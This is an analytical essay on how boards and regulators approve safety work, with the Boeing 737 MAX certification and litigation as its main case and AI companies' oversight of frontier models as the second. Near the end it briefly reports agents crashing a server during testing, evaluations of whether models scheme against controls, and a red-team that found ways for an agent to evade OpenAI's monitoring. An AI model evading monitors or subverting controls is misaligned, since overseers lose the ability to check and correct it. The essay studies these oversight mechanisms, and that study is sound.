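The FAA bears some responsibility for the four-second figure, which came from its guidance for test flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support that guidance. Test pilots, unlike airline pilots, also know which malfunction is coming.

Some evidence supports Boeing's view that crews could cope. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same malfunction on the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. But they needed instructions from a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit. Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the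 stick.

### Who at the FAA knew

Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the expanded MCAS "on numerous occasions". The committee accepted that some communications had mentioned the new operating range, but the FAA staff who knew about it were not necessarily the ones who needed to know.

| FAA staff | What they knew about the expanded MCAS |
|---|---|
| Staff at certification test flights | Boeing says they saw it operate |
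| The official who handled Boeing's request about the pilots' manual | Nothing, when he or she agreed to remove MCAS from it |
| The group that assessed pilot training | Not fully aware of MCAS at all, so it could not judge what training pilots needed |
| Technical staff reviewing certification documents | Some may have had briefings, but the documents would not have told them its inputs or limits |

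Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, made the request about the manual roughly three hours after the managers approved the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether he knew about their decision. That November, after MCAS had been "running rampant" in a simulator, he texted a colleague that he had "basically" lied to the regulators "unknowingly", which suggests he had not known. He nevertheless kept urging the FAA to leave MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and the final version did not mention it. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

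The safety assessment was also out of date. Boeing had sent the FAA an analysis of possible MCAS failures in 2014. Shareholders who sued Boeing alleged that this analysis ignored repeated activation, treated MCAS as not critical to safety, and stayed the same after the redesign (Zurn, 2021, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). The Joint Authorities Technical Review confirmed part of this, finding that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some other documents, including a preliminary safety assessment, to describe the expansion of MCAS to low speeds.

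Even a diligent reader at the FAA would have struggled to understand MCAS from Boeing's documents. Boeing had written many of them as revisions of documents for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was spread across several. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and the important assumptions appeared only in Boeing's internal papers.

Boeing also had a reason to make MCAS sound unremarkable. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that emphasising it as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact", so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing Speed Trim System. The House committee concedes that this was technically accurate and that Boeing gave the FAA some documents that called MCAS new. Still, busy officials had little reason to look closer at a system described this way.

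### Company employees who worked for the regulator

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Boeing paid the employees who checked its designs against the FAA's rules on the agency's behalf. Boeing's organisation for this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers.

The FAA had delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans at the start and 79 of 91 by November 2016. It initially kept approval of the two main safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. When it delegated the second, it also sent the analysis back for corrections, so FAA engineers were not due to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the MAX two months later.

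Delegation could have helped the FAA, because a Boeing engineer with delegated authority spotted the danger. In December 2015 the engineer asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA is the angle of attack). The engineer also raised concerns the following June, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him. Colleagues decided that neither problem required a redesign, and according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the engineer's concerns never reached the FAA.

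Boeing's procedures made this outcome more likely. Delegated employees had to try to settle problems inside Boeing's organisation first. They could contact the FAA directly only on narrow technical points, and had to summarise the conversation for Boeing's organisation afterwards. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of "undue pressure" on these employees.

Most aviation regulators use delegation, and the review team thought that even extensive delegation could be safe with enough oversight. But it thought the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

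Better information did not make the FAA act quickly after the first crash. The agency estimated that, without a software fix, MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two to three years on average, but it let the MAX keep flying with changes to the flight manual while Boeing worked on the software. In January 2019 an FAA office began reviewing how the agency had certified MCAS. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that a draft of the review found Boeing had met every certification requirement, but it also implied that the assumptions about pilots' reactions were faulty. FAA managers were still reading the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

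A regulator's approval needs to lapse, at least in part, when the product changes in a way that matters. The FAA approved the 737 MAX partly based on a description that had been roughly right in 2014, and nothing forced Boeing to submit an updated one. A regulator of AI models would face the same problem if a company changed a model after reporting on it. The review team recommended ways to return design changes to the FAA for review during certification, and told the agency to refuse descriptions scattered across several documents.

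### What Boeing's directors heard

Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, gave the fullest public account of the board. She was deciding whether the shareholders' case could continue, so she took their specific allegations as true. She also had board minutes, emails and other company records, but no court has tested the whole account at trial.

When the board approved development of the MAX in August 2011, the directors asked about engine options, the schedule and customer contracts. None asked how larger engines would affect safety, according to three people who were there. The board then gave the chief executive authority to settle the final design without coming back to it.

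None of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but concentrated on finance and on whether Boeing could build aircraft fast enough. Safety was not a regular item at board meetings, and management's monthly reports covered the business and its competitors. Boeing's internal Safety Review Board ranked below the most senior officers and had no link to the directors. In summer 2018 a manager at the MAX factory warned that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft, but his warning never reached the board.

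When the directors heard the word "safety", it usually referred to the workforce or the production line. After the second crash, chief executive Dennis Muilenburg added what he called safety metrics to his monthly report. These were counts of lost workdays, recordable injuries and near misses.

The first crash should have prompted the directors to ask for more information. Muilenburg waited a week to write to them, and his message assured them that the MAX fleet was safe without mentioning MCAS. The board's first call about the crash, on 23 November, was optional. In its talking points for the call, management explained MCAS but also noted that the head of the FAA believed the aircraft was safe. In December the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February, less than a month before the second crash, it decided to delay any investigation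 of its own.

### The Caremark duty

The shareholders relied on a duty named after Caremark, a 1996 Delaware case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of important risks, and must then monitor what it reports. They can be personally liable if they set up no such system or consciously ignore the one they have.

These claims rarely succeed, and judges have called them possibly the hardest in company law to win. The directors must have known they were failing in their duty, so carelessness is not enough. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. To take over that decision, Boeing's shareholders had to show, with specific facts, that a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. A court will not infer that likelihood just because something went badly wrong.

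Boeing's shareholders benefited from *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 ruling about an ice cream maker. Contaminated ice cream had killed three customers, and the company's board had no committee, schedule or reporting rule for food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court held that boards must be especially rigorous about "mission critical" risks. Zurn found the allegations about aircraft safety at Boeing remarkably similar to those in *Marchand*. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, place her decision among recent cases in which product-safety disasters exposed directors to possible liability.

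The directors argued that they had overseen the MAX's safety by tracking the FAA's certification. Zurn rejected this because meeting a regulator's requirements did not show that the board had a safety reporting system of its own. The argument was also weak in practice, because the FAA relied so heavily on Boeing's employees and documents that directors who relied on the FAA were largely relying on Boeing's management.

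The shareholders still had to show that the directors knew they were falling short, and Zurn pointed to the directors' own emails as evidence. Five days after the second crash, Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality, partly to provide "necessary information for the Board". He later recalled that at Medtronic, where he and a fellow Boeing director had served on the board, every meeting began with product quality and safety. His emails show that at least two Boeing directors had seen a better system, though it is a little uncomfortable that some of the best evidence against the directors came from one who was trying to fix the problem.

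Zurn let the claim proceed over both the lack of a reporting system and the board's response to the first crash. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers and those about Muilenburg's retirement pay.

The directors had some grounds for complaint. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) highlights Zurn's view that if Boeing's documents contained no evidence clearing the directors, she could infer that none existed. In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that she had seen only part of the record and said they were confident the full record would help them.

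In November 2021, before a trial could test the claims, the directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, which also agreed to appoint another director with safety expertise and to create an ombudsperson for employees doing delegated FAA work. The settlement was very large for a case of this kind, but it was little more than 1% of the $20 billion that Boeing estimated the crashes had cost it, excluding litigation.

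The lesson for a board is to have a source of safety news that does not depend on the chief executive passing it on. Such a source might not have alerted Boeing's directors to the sensor problem in 2016, because engineers well below them had considered it and not pursued it. It would have been much more useful after the first crash, when Boeing's own analysis supported the FAA's view that the risk was unacceptable unless MCAS was changed, but the directors were hearing that the aircraft was safe.

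### The reforms and the door plug

Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019 and soon afterwards set up a way for employees' safety complaints to reach directors. Boeing also redesigned MCAS to compare readings from two sensors. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020.

The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses much of what went wrong with MCAS. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates certain safety findings. It also approves each employee who does delegated work, and the law protects those employees' right to speak directly to the agency.

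On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to allow a repair, and nobody had recorded the removal as required. The investigators blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and criticised the FAA's oversight.

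The accident shows how little a safety committee can learn about work that nobody has recorded. It doesn't show that the certification reforms failed, since they dealt mainly with design and this was a manufacturing error. In an FAA audit after the accident, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks on MAX production. Later that year, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA's oversight was not effective at finding and resolving production problems.

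In February 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 law found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised its delegated work to reduce interference, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against the employees who did that work, for instance through their pay.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations around the time of the door-plug accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressured a colleague, who held delegated authority, to sign off a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the colleague had found that it did not meet the standards. There had been similar pressure in the years before the crashes, but this time the FAA found out about it.

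## Why approval often carries little information

In nearly every case so far, someone on the drafter's side knew an important fact that the approving body did not. The Nimrod team had reports containing the fact but did not read them carefully, Boeing's directors never asked, and California's emergency office has no express power to ask.

| Ratifying body | What the drafter knew | What the body received | What it learned later, and from whom | What it could do |
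|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2022–23 | Which models the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had reviewed | Management's own account | That ChatGPT was out, from Twitter; that the DSB had reportedly approved one GPT-4 enhancement, not three, from records Toner requested | Ask for records; dismiss the chief executive |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), 2026 | That agents under test had crashed a server days before testing resumed | Not public | Not public | Halt a release; its power over tests is unclear |
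| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | How close the models were to each threshold | Proposed policy changes; Risk Reports, usually after two executives had approved them | METR's objections to the February report, in May; the gap in contractor screening, from Anthropic, by August | The board can refuse a policy change; the trust can request an outside review or replace directors |
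| California | The evidence behind each finding | The published framework and confidential summaries | A possible breach by OpenAI, from the Midas Project | Sue over a broken framework, but not reject a lax one |
| EU AI Office | The evidence behind each finding | The full framework and a report on each model | The Hugging Face attack, from OpenAI | Demand answers, fine the company, restrict sales |
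| Nimrod project team | That 40% of the hazards were still open | Full reports, and a presentation that left the number out | That a duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004; the rest from Haddon-Cave's inquiry | Refuse the work |
| FAA, for the 737 MAX | That MCAS had become much more powerful | Some documents describing the older version | How dangerous MCAS was, from analysis after the first crash | Refuse certification; ground the aircraft |
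| Boeing's board | That a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS | Monthly reports on the business | What MCAS was, from management, after the first crash | Order an investigation; dismiss the chief executive |

It is hard to judge what a board or regulator knew from the power it had. The FAA could have kept the Boeing 737 MAX on the ground, and OpenAI's board could dismiss Sam Altman, but both lacked facts that fairly junior employees had.

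### Where the information got lost

A board that meets a few times a year mostly discusses what management puts in front of it. OpenAI's directors heard about the launches that management thought worth mentioning, and Boeing's heard mostly about the business. Management's control of the agenda does not explain what happened with the Nimrod, because the handover meetings were held to consider the safety case. Such control also matters less in the EU, where the Code specifies what a company must send and the AI Office chooses its own questions.

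Summaries did more damage at the FAA because they left out Boeing's most important assumptions. The EU mostly avoids this problem with companies that signed the Code, because those companies must send it unredacted frameworks and, eventually, full test results. But access to evidence is not enough, since the Nimrod team also had the full reports.

Vague triggers caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and they leave Anthropic's executives to judge when the marginal-risk exception applies. OpenAI's rule on DSB review was clearer, but the directors could not apply it to the test in India because they did not hear about the test.

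Descriptions also go out of date, as both OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Boeing's account of MCAS did. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, by contrast, was about what current documents meant.

Some bodies relied on another reviewer who had checked too little, as Boeing's directors did with the FAA and the Nimrod team may have done with QinetiQ. California avoids this problem because no state official has to judge whether a framework is any good.

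### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why someone with the right to overrule a subordinate may seldom do so. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

Their model has a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as management. The agent looks into several possible projects and recommends one. The principal can also investigate, which takes time and effort, and can always overrule the agent.

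With probability E, her investigation succeeds and she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If it fails, she depends on the agent. He knows what the projects are worth with probability e, and he recommends his own favourite. That project is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well his interests match hers. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect:

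EB + (1 − E)eαB

The second term covers cases where the principal rubber-stamps the agent's proposal. She accepts it without being informed because αB is better than nothing, and a project she picked blindly could be disastrous. The principal keeps formal authority, but the agent has real authority. Suppose a board understands one proposal in ten and its staff understand nine in ten. The staff's preference then determines the outcome in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, although the board could have overruled them every time.

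The principal keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals its expected benefit, (1 − αe)B. She therefore looks less closely if she trusts the agent (high α), if he seems well informed (high e) or if she has little at stake (low B). An AI company's board has a good reason to read less when its safety team is capable and well-meaning.

Approval carries even less information when the principal is overloaded or rushed. A principal who oversees too many activities loses control of them, and one with a short deadline makes only a cursory check. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. The EU's AI Office can be in a similar position when a company adopts a framework shortly before a release, though the office can keep asking questions afterwards.

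Adding more approvers may not help. If several approvers share the benefit of a good decision, each gains only part of it from investigating and may leave the work to the others. This free-riding reduces scrutiny unless investigating gets harder very quickly as one person does more, in which case many people doing a little can find out more than one person doing a lot. The Nimrod's three organisations fit the case in which free-riding reduces scrutiny.

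#### Where the model fits badly

In the basic model, blind approval makes sense because the agent's favourite project is never bad for the principal. A flawed safety framework, however, could be very bad for her and for everyone else. Aghion and Tirole consider a harmful project in a footnote. If the agent can supply facts that the principal can verify, she can withhold approval until he uses them to rule out the harmful option.

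Withholding approval until the evidence is complete requires much less expertise than writing the proposal. The Nimrod team could have refused to sign until BAE had classified every hazard. An AI company's board would find this harder with a claim that a model is "very unlikely" to be hiding its goals, because nobody can yet give the directors conclusive evidence.

In the model, close supervision also makes an agent put less effort into finding good projects, because he expects the principal to overrule him. That is a reason to let specialists design their own tests, but a board can still check whether they ran them. Aghion and Tirole note that when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement, more checking improves behaviour. The same applies to whether the DSB had reviewed an AI model, so OpenAI's directors could have asked about that constantly without discouraging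 anyone's research.

### Why a chief executive may keep quiet

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; published in the Journal of Finance in 2007) explains why a chief executive may withhold information from the board. The board both advises and monitors him. He likes advice because it makes the company more valuable and leaves him in charge, but he dislikes monitoring because the board may impose a project he doesn't want. Being overruled could also weaken his authority over his staff.

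In the model, the chief executive learns something about the company's options and decides whether to tell the board. The board then decides how closely to monitor him. If its monitoring succeeds, the board chooses the project. Otherwise he chooses, with the board's advice. Telling the board more improves its advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere. A more independent board monitors more closely, so beyond some level of independence he stops sharing what he knows. Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board, because he will tell it more.

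The board could try to punish management for withholding information, but Adams and Ferreira assume that this doesn't work, partly because part-time directors may not know what information they need. Toner was in much the same position with the test in India.

The theory fits OpenAI in 2023 fairly well, since the outside directors had real independence and Altman had reason to fear their interference. It explains Boeing less well, because the directors asked so little about aircraft safety that management had hardly any monitoring to avoid. Management may have thought that safety was not the board's concern.

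The model is about what is best for shareholders, so it doesn't show that AI companies need friendlier boards. People outside the company gain little from a chief executive who feels comfortable with his directors. Adams and Ferreira also consider separating the board's advising and monitoring roles, as countries with two-tier boards do, so that the chief executive can speak freely to his advisers, but the monitors would still need a source of information.

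### How much an approval should reassure anyone

Suppose that 20 out of 100 frameworks have a serious gap, and that a board approves all 80 sound ones. The amount of information an approval carries then depends on how many of the other 20 the board rejects.

| Share of gaps the board catches | Frameworks it rejects | Frameworks it approves | Approved frameworks with a gap | Chance of a gap after approval |
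|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
| 30% | 6 | 94 | 14 | 14 ÷ 94 ≈ 15% |
| 90% | 18 | 82 | 2 | 2 ÷ 82 ≈ 2% |

Approval multiplies the odds of a gap by the share of gaps that the board misses. If the board catches nothing, its approval leaves the odds unchanged. Here the odds start at 20 to 80, and approval by a board that catches 30% of gaps lowers them to 14 to 80, so the chance of a gap falls from 20% to about 15%. That board has done some real work, but its approval should reassure an outsider only slightly.

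A second reviewer helps only if it reviews the framework independently. If it caught 30% of the 14 remaining gaps, about ten would still be missed, and the chance would fall from 15% to about 11%. If it signed because the first reviewer had, the chance would not change.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true share of AI frameworks with serious gaps. An outsider also can't see how often a board catches those gaps. The obvious clue is how often it rejects a framework, since the most careful board in the example rejects 18 in 100 and the most careless rejects none.

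### How often boards refuse

Boards hardly ever refuse to approve a proposal. In *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) studied detailed minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes covered a year at each company between 2007 and 2009 and recorded a total of 155 board meetings, 247 committee meetings and 2,459 decisions or updates.

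The boards disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time. They asked for more information or an update on 8% of the issues, and they considered only one option on 99%. But in 63% of the meetings they asked for more information, took some initiative of their own or declined to vote fully with the chief executive. The researchers call them "active monitors", which seems fair, although management had nearly always chosen the single option under discussion.

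In the working-paper version, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) give examples that reveal more than the averages. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive kept the board informed about the candidates, then chose one and told the directors afterwards. They voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. At another company, the chief executive stopped reporting operational figures to the board after those figures got worse.

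The sample is small and unusual. Ministers appointed the directors, who earned only a few hundred dollars a meeting. One researcher did all the coding, and the minutes leave out conversations between meetings.

Newer figures from South Korea are more lopsided. The Asia Business Daily's *Heads Retreat, Boards Rendered Powerless... Responsible Management Still Distant for Major Conglomerates* (2025) reports the Korea Fair Trade Commission's finding that boards in large business groups passed 9,581 of 9,618 items, or 99.62%, exactly as proposed. The Asia Business Daily's *Survey of Board Agendas at 100 Listed Affiliates of Top Conglomerates* (June 2026) found that dissent had led boards to reject or defer only eight of 2,929 items. In most of those eight, insiders or the controlling shareholder already agreed with the outside directors.

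A board's independence from the owners makes little difference to these approval rates. The Asia Business Daily's *163 Companies with Unregistered Executives Who Do Not Take Responsibility* reports that, a year earlier, boards approved every item as proposed where the controlling family held at least 30% of the seats, and 99.3% of items where it held less than 10%.

Who the directors are may matter more. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao) examined individual votes at Chinese public companies from 2004 to 2012. Directors who cared more about their careers were more likely to dissent, and dissenters later gained more outside directorships. If this holds elsewhere, people such as Kolter and Christiano, who have reputations to protect outside OpenAI, may be somewhat more willing to dissent.

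None of this research covers AI companies, and ordinary board business is a poor comparison for a safety framework. Most agenda items are leases, budgets and appointments, and far fewer than one in five may deserve rejection. A 2.5% rejection rate therefore doesn't show that a board misses most serious gaps. It would if one proposal in five had such a gap, because the board could then catch at most an eighth of them.

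### Correction before the vote

Rare dissent could also mean that boards fix proposals before they vote. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed frameworks have a gap, and a board that catches 90% of gaps sends 18 back for the drafters to repair. It then approves all 100, two of which still have a gap. A board that rubber-stamps every framework would have the same voting record, but 20 of the frameworks it approved would have a gap.

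The best evidence for this objection comes from the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which rules on government requests for surveillance. Lawfare puts its approval rate at over 99%. In 2013 the FISC told Congress that 24.4% of the matters submitted from July to September had been substantively changed because of its questions or actions. It added that the government altered or withheld many other applications before final submission, often after hearing that a judge was unlikely to approve them. James Boasberg, a former presiding judge, has said that the court requires changes to about one request in five, according to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*.

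The court reported these figures about itself, and some of the changes may have mattered little. Still, the figures show that a high approval rate alone is not enough to conclude that a reviewer is a rubber stamp.

The Israeli minutes partly support the objection, because directors often disagreed during discussion and then voted together. But agreement can also mean that the board gave in. Two boards thought their chief executive's proposed budget was much too high. One made its chief executive prepare a new budget with large cuts. The other approved the original figures after its chief executive said that interference would verge on a vote of no confidence, and a count of votes would record that approval as agreement.

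South Korean boards show less sign of correcting proposals. The Asia Business Daily found only nine items that boards amended because of outside directors' comments and then approved. One outside director said that companies often avoid submitting items likely to fail. That might mean the directors deter bad proposals, or that management finds a way to act without asking them.

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often a principal overrules an agent, but warn that the count needs correcting for proposals the agent never makes. A low count could also reflect a sensible policy because, as they point out, a superior may deliberately overrule only on important matters to avoid discouraging initiative elsewhere.

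#### What records would settle it

To distinguish correction from a rubber stamp, an investigator would want:

- the first version that management submitted, beside the approved one, with the source of each change
- the body's questions, the answers and the dates of both
- any proposals that management withdrew or postponed after talking to the body
- the date on which members received the evidence, and what they received.

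If a board or regulator corrects the proposals it reviews, its questions should lead to substantive changes, such as a lower threshold or an extra test. With a rubber stamp, the submitted and approved versions would match, or any changes would come from management's lawyers. The record might also show few changes if the drafters had learned to anticipate objections. An investigator could check for this by comparing early internal drafts with the submitted version, or by seeing whether proposals became stricter after a demanding director joined.

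Minutes would help too. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) compares two measures of disagreement on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, the spread of members' published economic projections and the disagreement that a reader can infer from the minutes. The correlation between them is 0.00, so the minutes contain information that is missing from the published projections.

The SSC reportedly asked for more data, which looks like correction, but OpenAI has not published what changed as a result. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's board or trust changed anything in version 2.2 or 3.0. The Nimrod case is much clearer, because QinetiQ signed off reports it had not read.

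### What approval does even without understanding

Approval leaves a dated record of the approved text. This gave the Midas Project a text to compare with OpenAI's release, and it let Haddon-Cave work out who had accepted which reports and what they contained. Publication or careful filing could create a similar record without a vote, but people tend to keep better track of documents that need a signature.

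Approval also identifies who is responsible. Critics of Anthropic's version 3.0 know that the board had to approve it, whereas Google DeepMind's framework doesn't identify anyone they can hold responsible. Too many signatures can undo this benefit, since each signatory may assume that another did the checking.

Approval can also create legal exposure. Directors who approved a safety framework will find it harder to argue that safety was outside their job, and Delaware's Caremark duty can make them personally liable for certain failures of oversight. Aghion and Tirole describe a growing view among legal specialists that directors should bear more liability when they oversee fewer activities, because they then have more real control. On that view, a committee that oversees only safety should bear more liability than a full board.

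Some evidence suggests that personal liability changes how directors behave. A governance expert told The Asia Business Daily that audit committees had become established in South Korea because directors face clear and significant liability for accounting fraud, while nomination and pay committees had not because their members face no immediate consequences. But insurance can weaken the threat of liability, as it did for Boeing's directors, whose insurers were there to pay their settlement.

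Finally, a body whose consent is necessary can make management wait. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who waits longer is more likely to find out what a project is worth before she decides, but she may delay a good one. The SSC has reportedly delayed models, but California cannot, and Anthropic's trust usually sees a Risk Report too late to do so. Someone can delay a decision to ask questions without knowing what is wrong. By her own account, Murati sent GPT-4 Turbo to the DSB knowing only that two versions of the legal advice conflicted.

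## Designs that make the approver understand scope and triggers

Companies, researchers and regulators have proposed or tried several ways to make approval better informed, but most address only one or two causes of ignorance. For example, a second opinion doesn't help a director who cannot tell what a framework requires, nor does a clear framework help if the director never hears about an incident.

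### A written case against going ahead

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that call for structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The guidelines could give OpenAI's overseers an argument against the company's own conclusion. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

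卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for weaknesses in the safety argument and assesses the risk separately. The team in charge of the training must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) get access to the documents, and auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new problem could invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run.

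The dissent report counters one-sided summaries. A part-time director is unlikely to find a weak experiment in a long document, but can read two specialists' accounts of it and ask why they differ. At the Nimrod handover, a single sentence giving the number of hazards still open could have been a useful dissent report.

Individual vetoes help with a different problem, which is that several approvers tend to leave the work to each other. Someone with a veto can stop a run without winning over a majority. But the veto-holders are all managers, and at least one of them may run the research that a veto would interrupt. The SSC can access the documents, but this is weaker than receiving them before a run starts, because the committee must still know when to look.

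IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already putting the recommendations into practice. Leaders responsible for a training run should also be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take dissent seriously, though the strength of that reason depends largely on how much the same reviews reward finishing on time.

No dissent report appears to be public yet, so the evidence for this design is indirect. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, a 2001 paper by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, reports an experiment in which people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people playing devil's advocate. OpenAI would therefore do better to look for an employee who already has doubts about a run than to assign the report by rota, because a rota could easily produce a few safe objections and standard replies.

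In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He argues that reviewers will therefore rely on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to continue, and that companies may carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". He also thinks blocking only dangerous releases may slow progress too late. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the second point because they apply before training continues. They don't address the first, but an honest dissent report would at least show directors how weak the best available argument was.

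### Staff who answer to the board

A board could also hire a few people of its own to read the evidence, prepare questions and follow up on the answers. The board would choose them, set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them. This addresses the directors' lack of time and management's control of the agenda. OpenAI's directors had no list of safety reviews in 2022, and someone working for the board could have kept one.

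A direct reporting line does something similar with employees the company already has. In August 2026, OpenAI told The Next Web that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). This arrangement is normal, but it means bad news from all three areas can reach the board through one manager. A second reporting line, to the SSC, would let each leader meet the committee regularly without other executives present. The leaders would be better protected if the company also needed the committee's consent to dismiss them or cut their pay.

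There is little direct evidence on how well reporting lines from staff to the board work for AI safety. OpenAI's directors in 2023 learned most from two executives who came forward privately, which suggests that staff had useful information but thought it risky to share. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reviews reasons why employees censor themselves. They fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, and may have a large financial stake in a release. For these reasons, a reporting line can go unused for years, and the board cannot tell whether the silence means that nothing is wrong.

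The board's staff can lose their independence more gradually. They depend on the company's specialists for explanations and, like Anthropic's trustees, they may hope for a job there. Fixed terms would help, but the board would lose people just as they have learned how the company works.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work on a company's premises with access to its models, records and staff. They can examine evidence the drafter did not select, so the approver depends less on the drafter. They may also notice problems while there is still time to act.

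Sam Altman promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Dario Amodei has since proposed that the law require embedded evaluators. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would put independent examiners inside AI companies, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. It notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being built.

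OpenAI has delivered part of what Altman promised. Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire joined METR in the November pilots. Apollo studies whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce builds tools for understanding AI behaviour, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
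| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site; findings for OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

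The terms give assessors less access than an employee has. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the access "scoped", meaning it covers agreed subjects. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

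The rule on conversations with employees may matter most. As Mowshowitz quotes the terms, Apollo cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has a decent reason, since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong, but it gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence that the mechanics at RAF Kinloss could have supplied about the Nimrod. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

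The best evidence for this design predates the pilots. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes how two outside researchers with deep access spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began.

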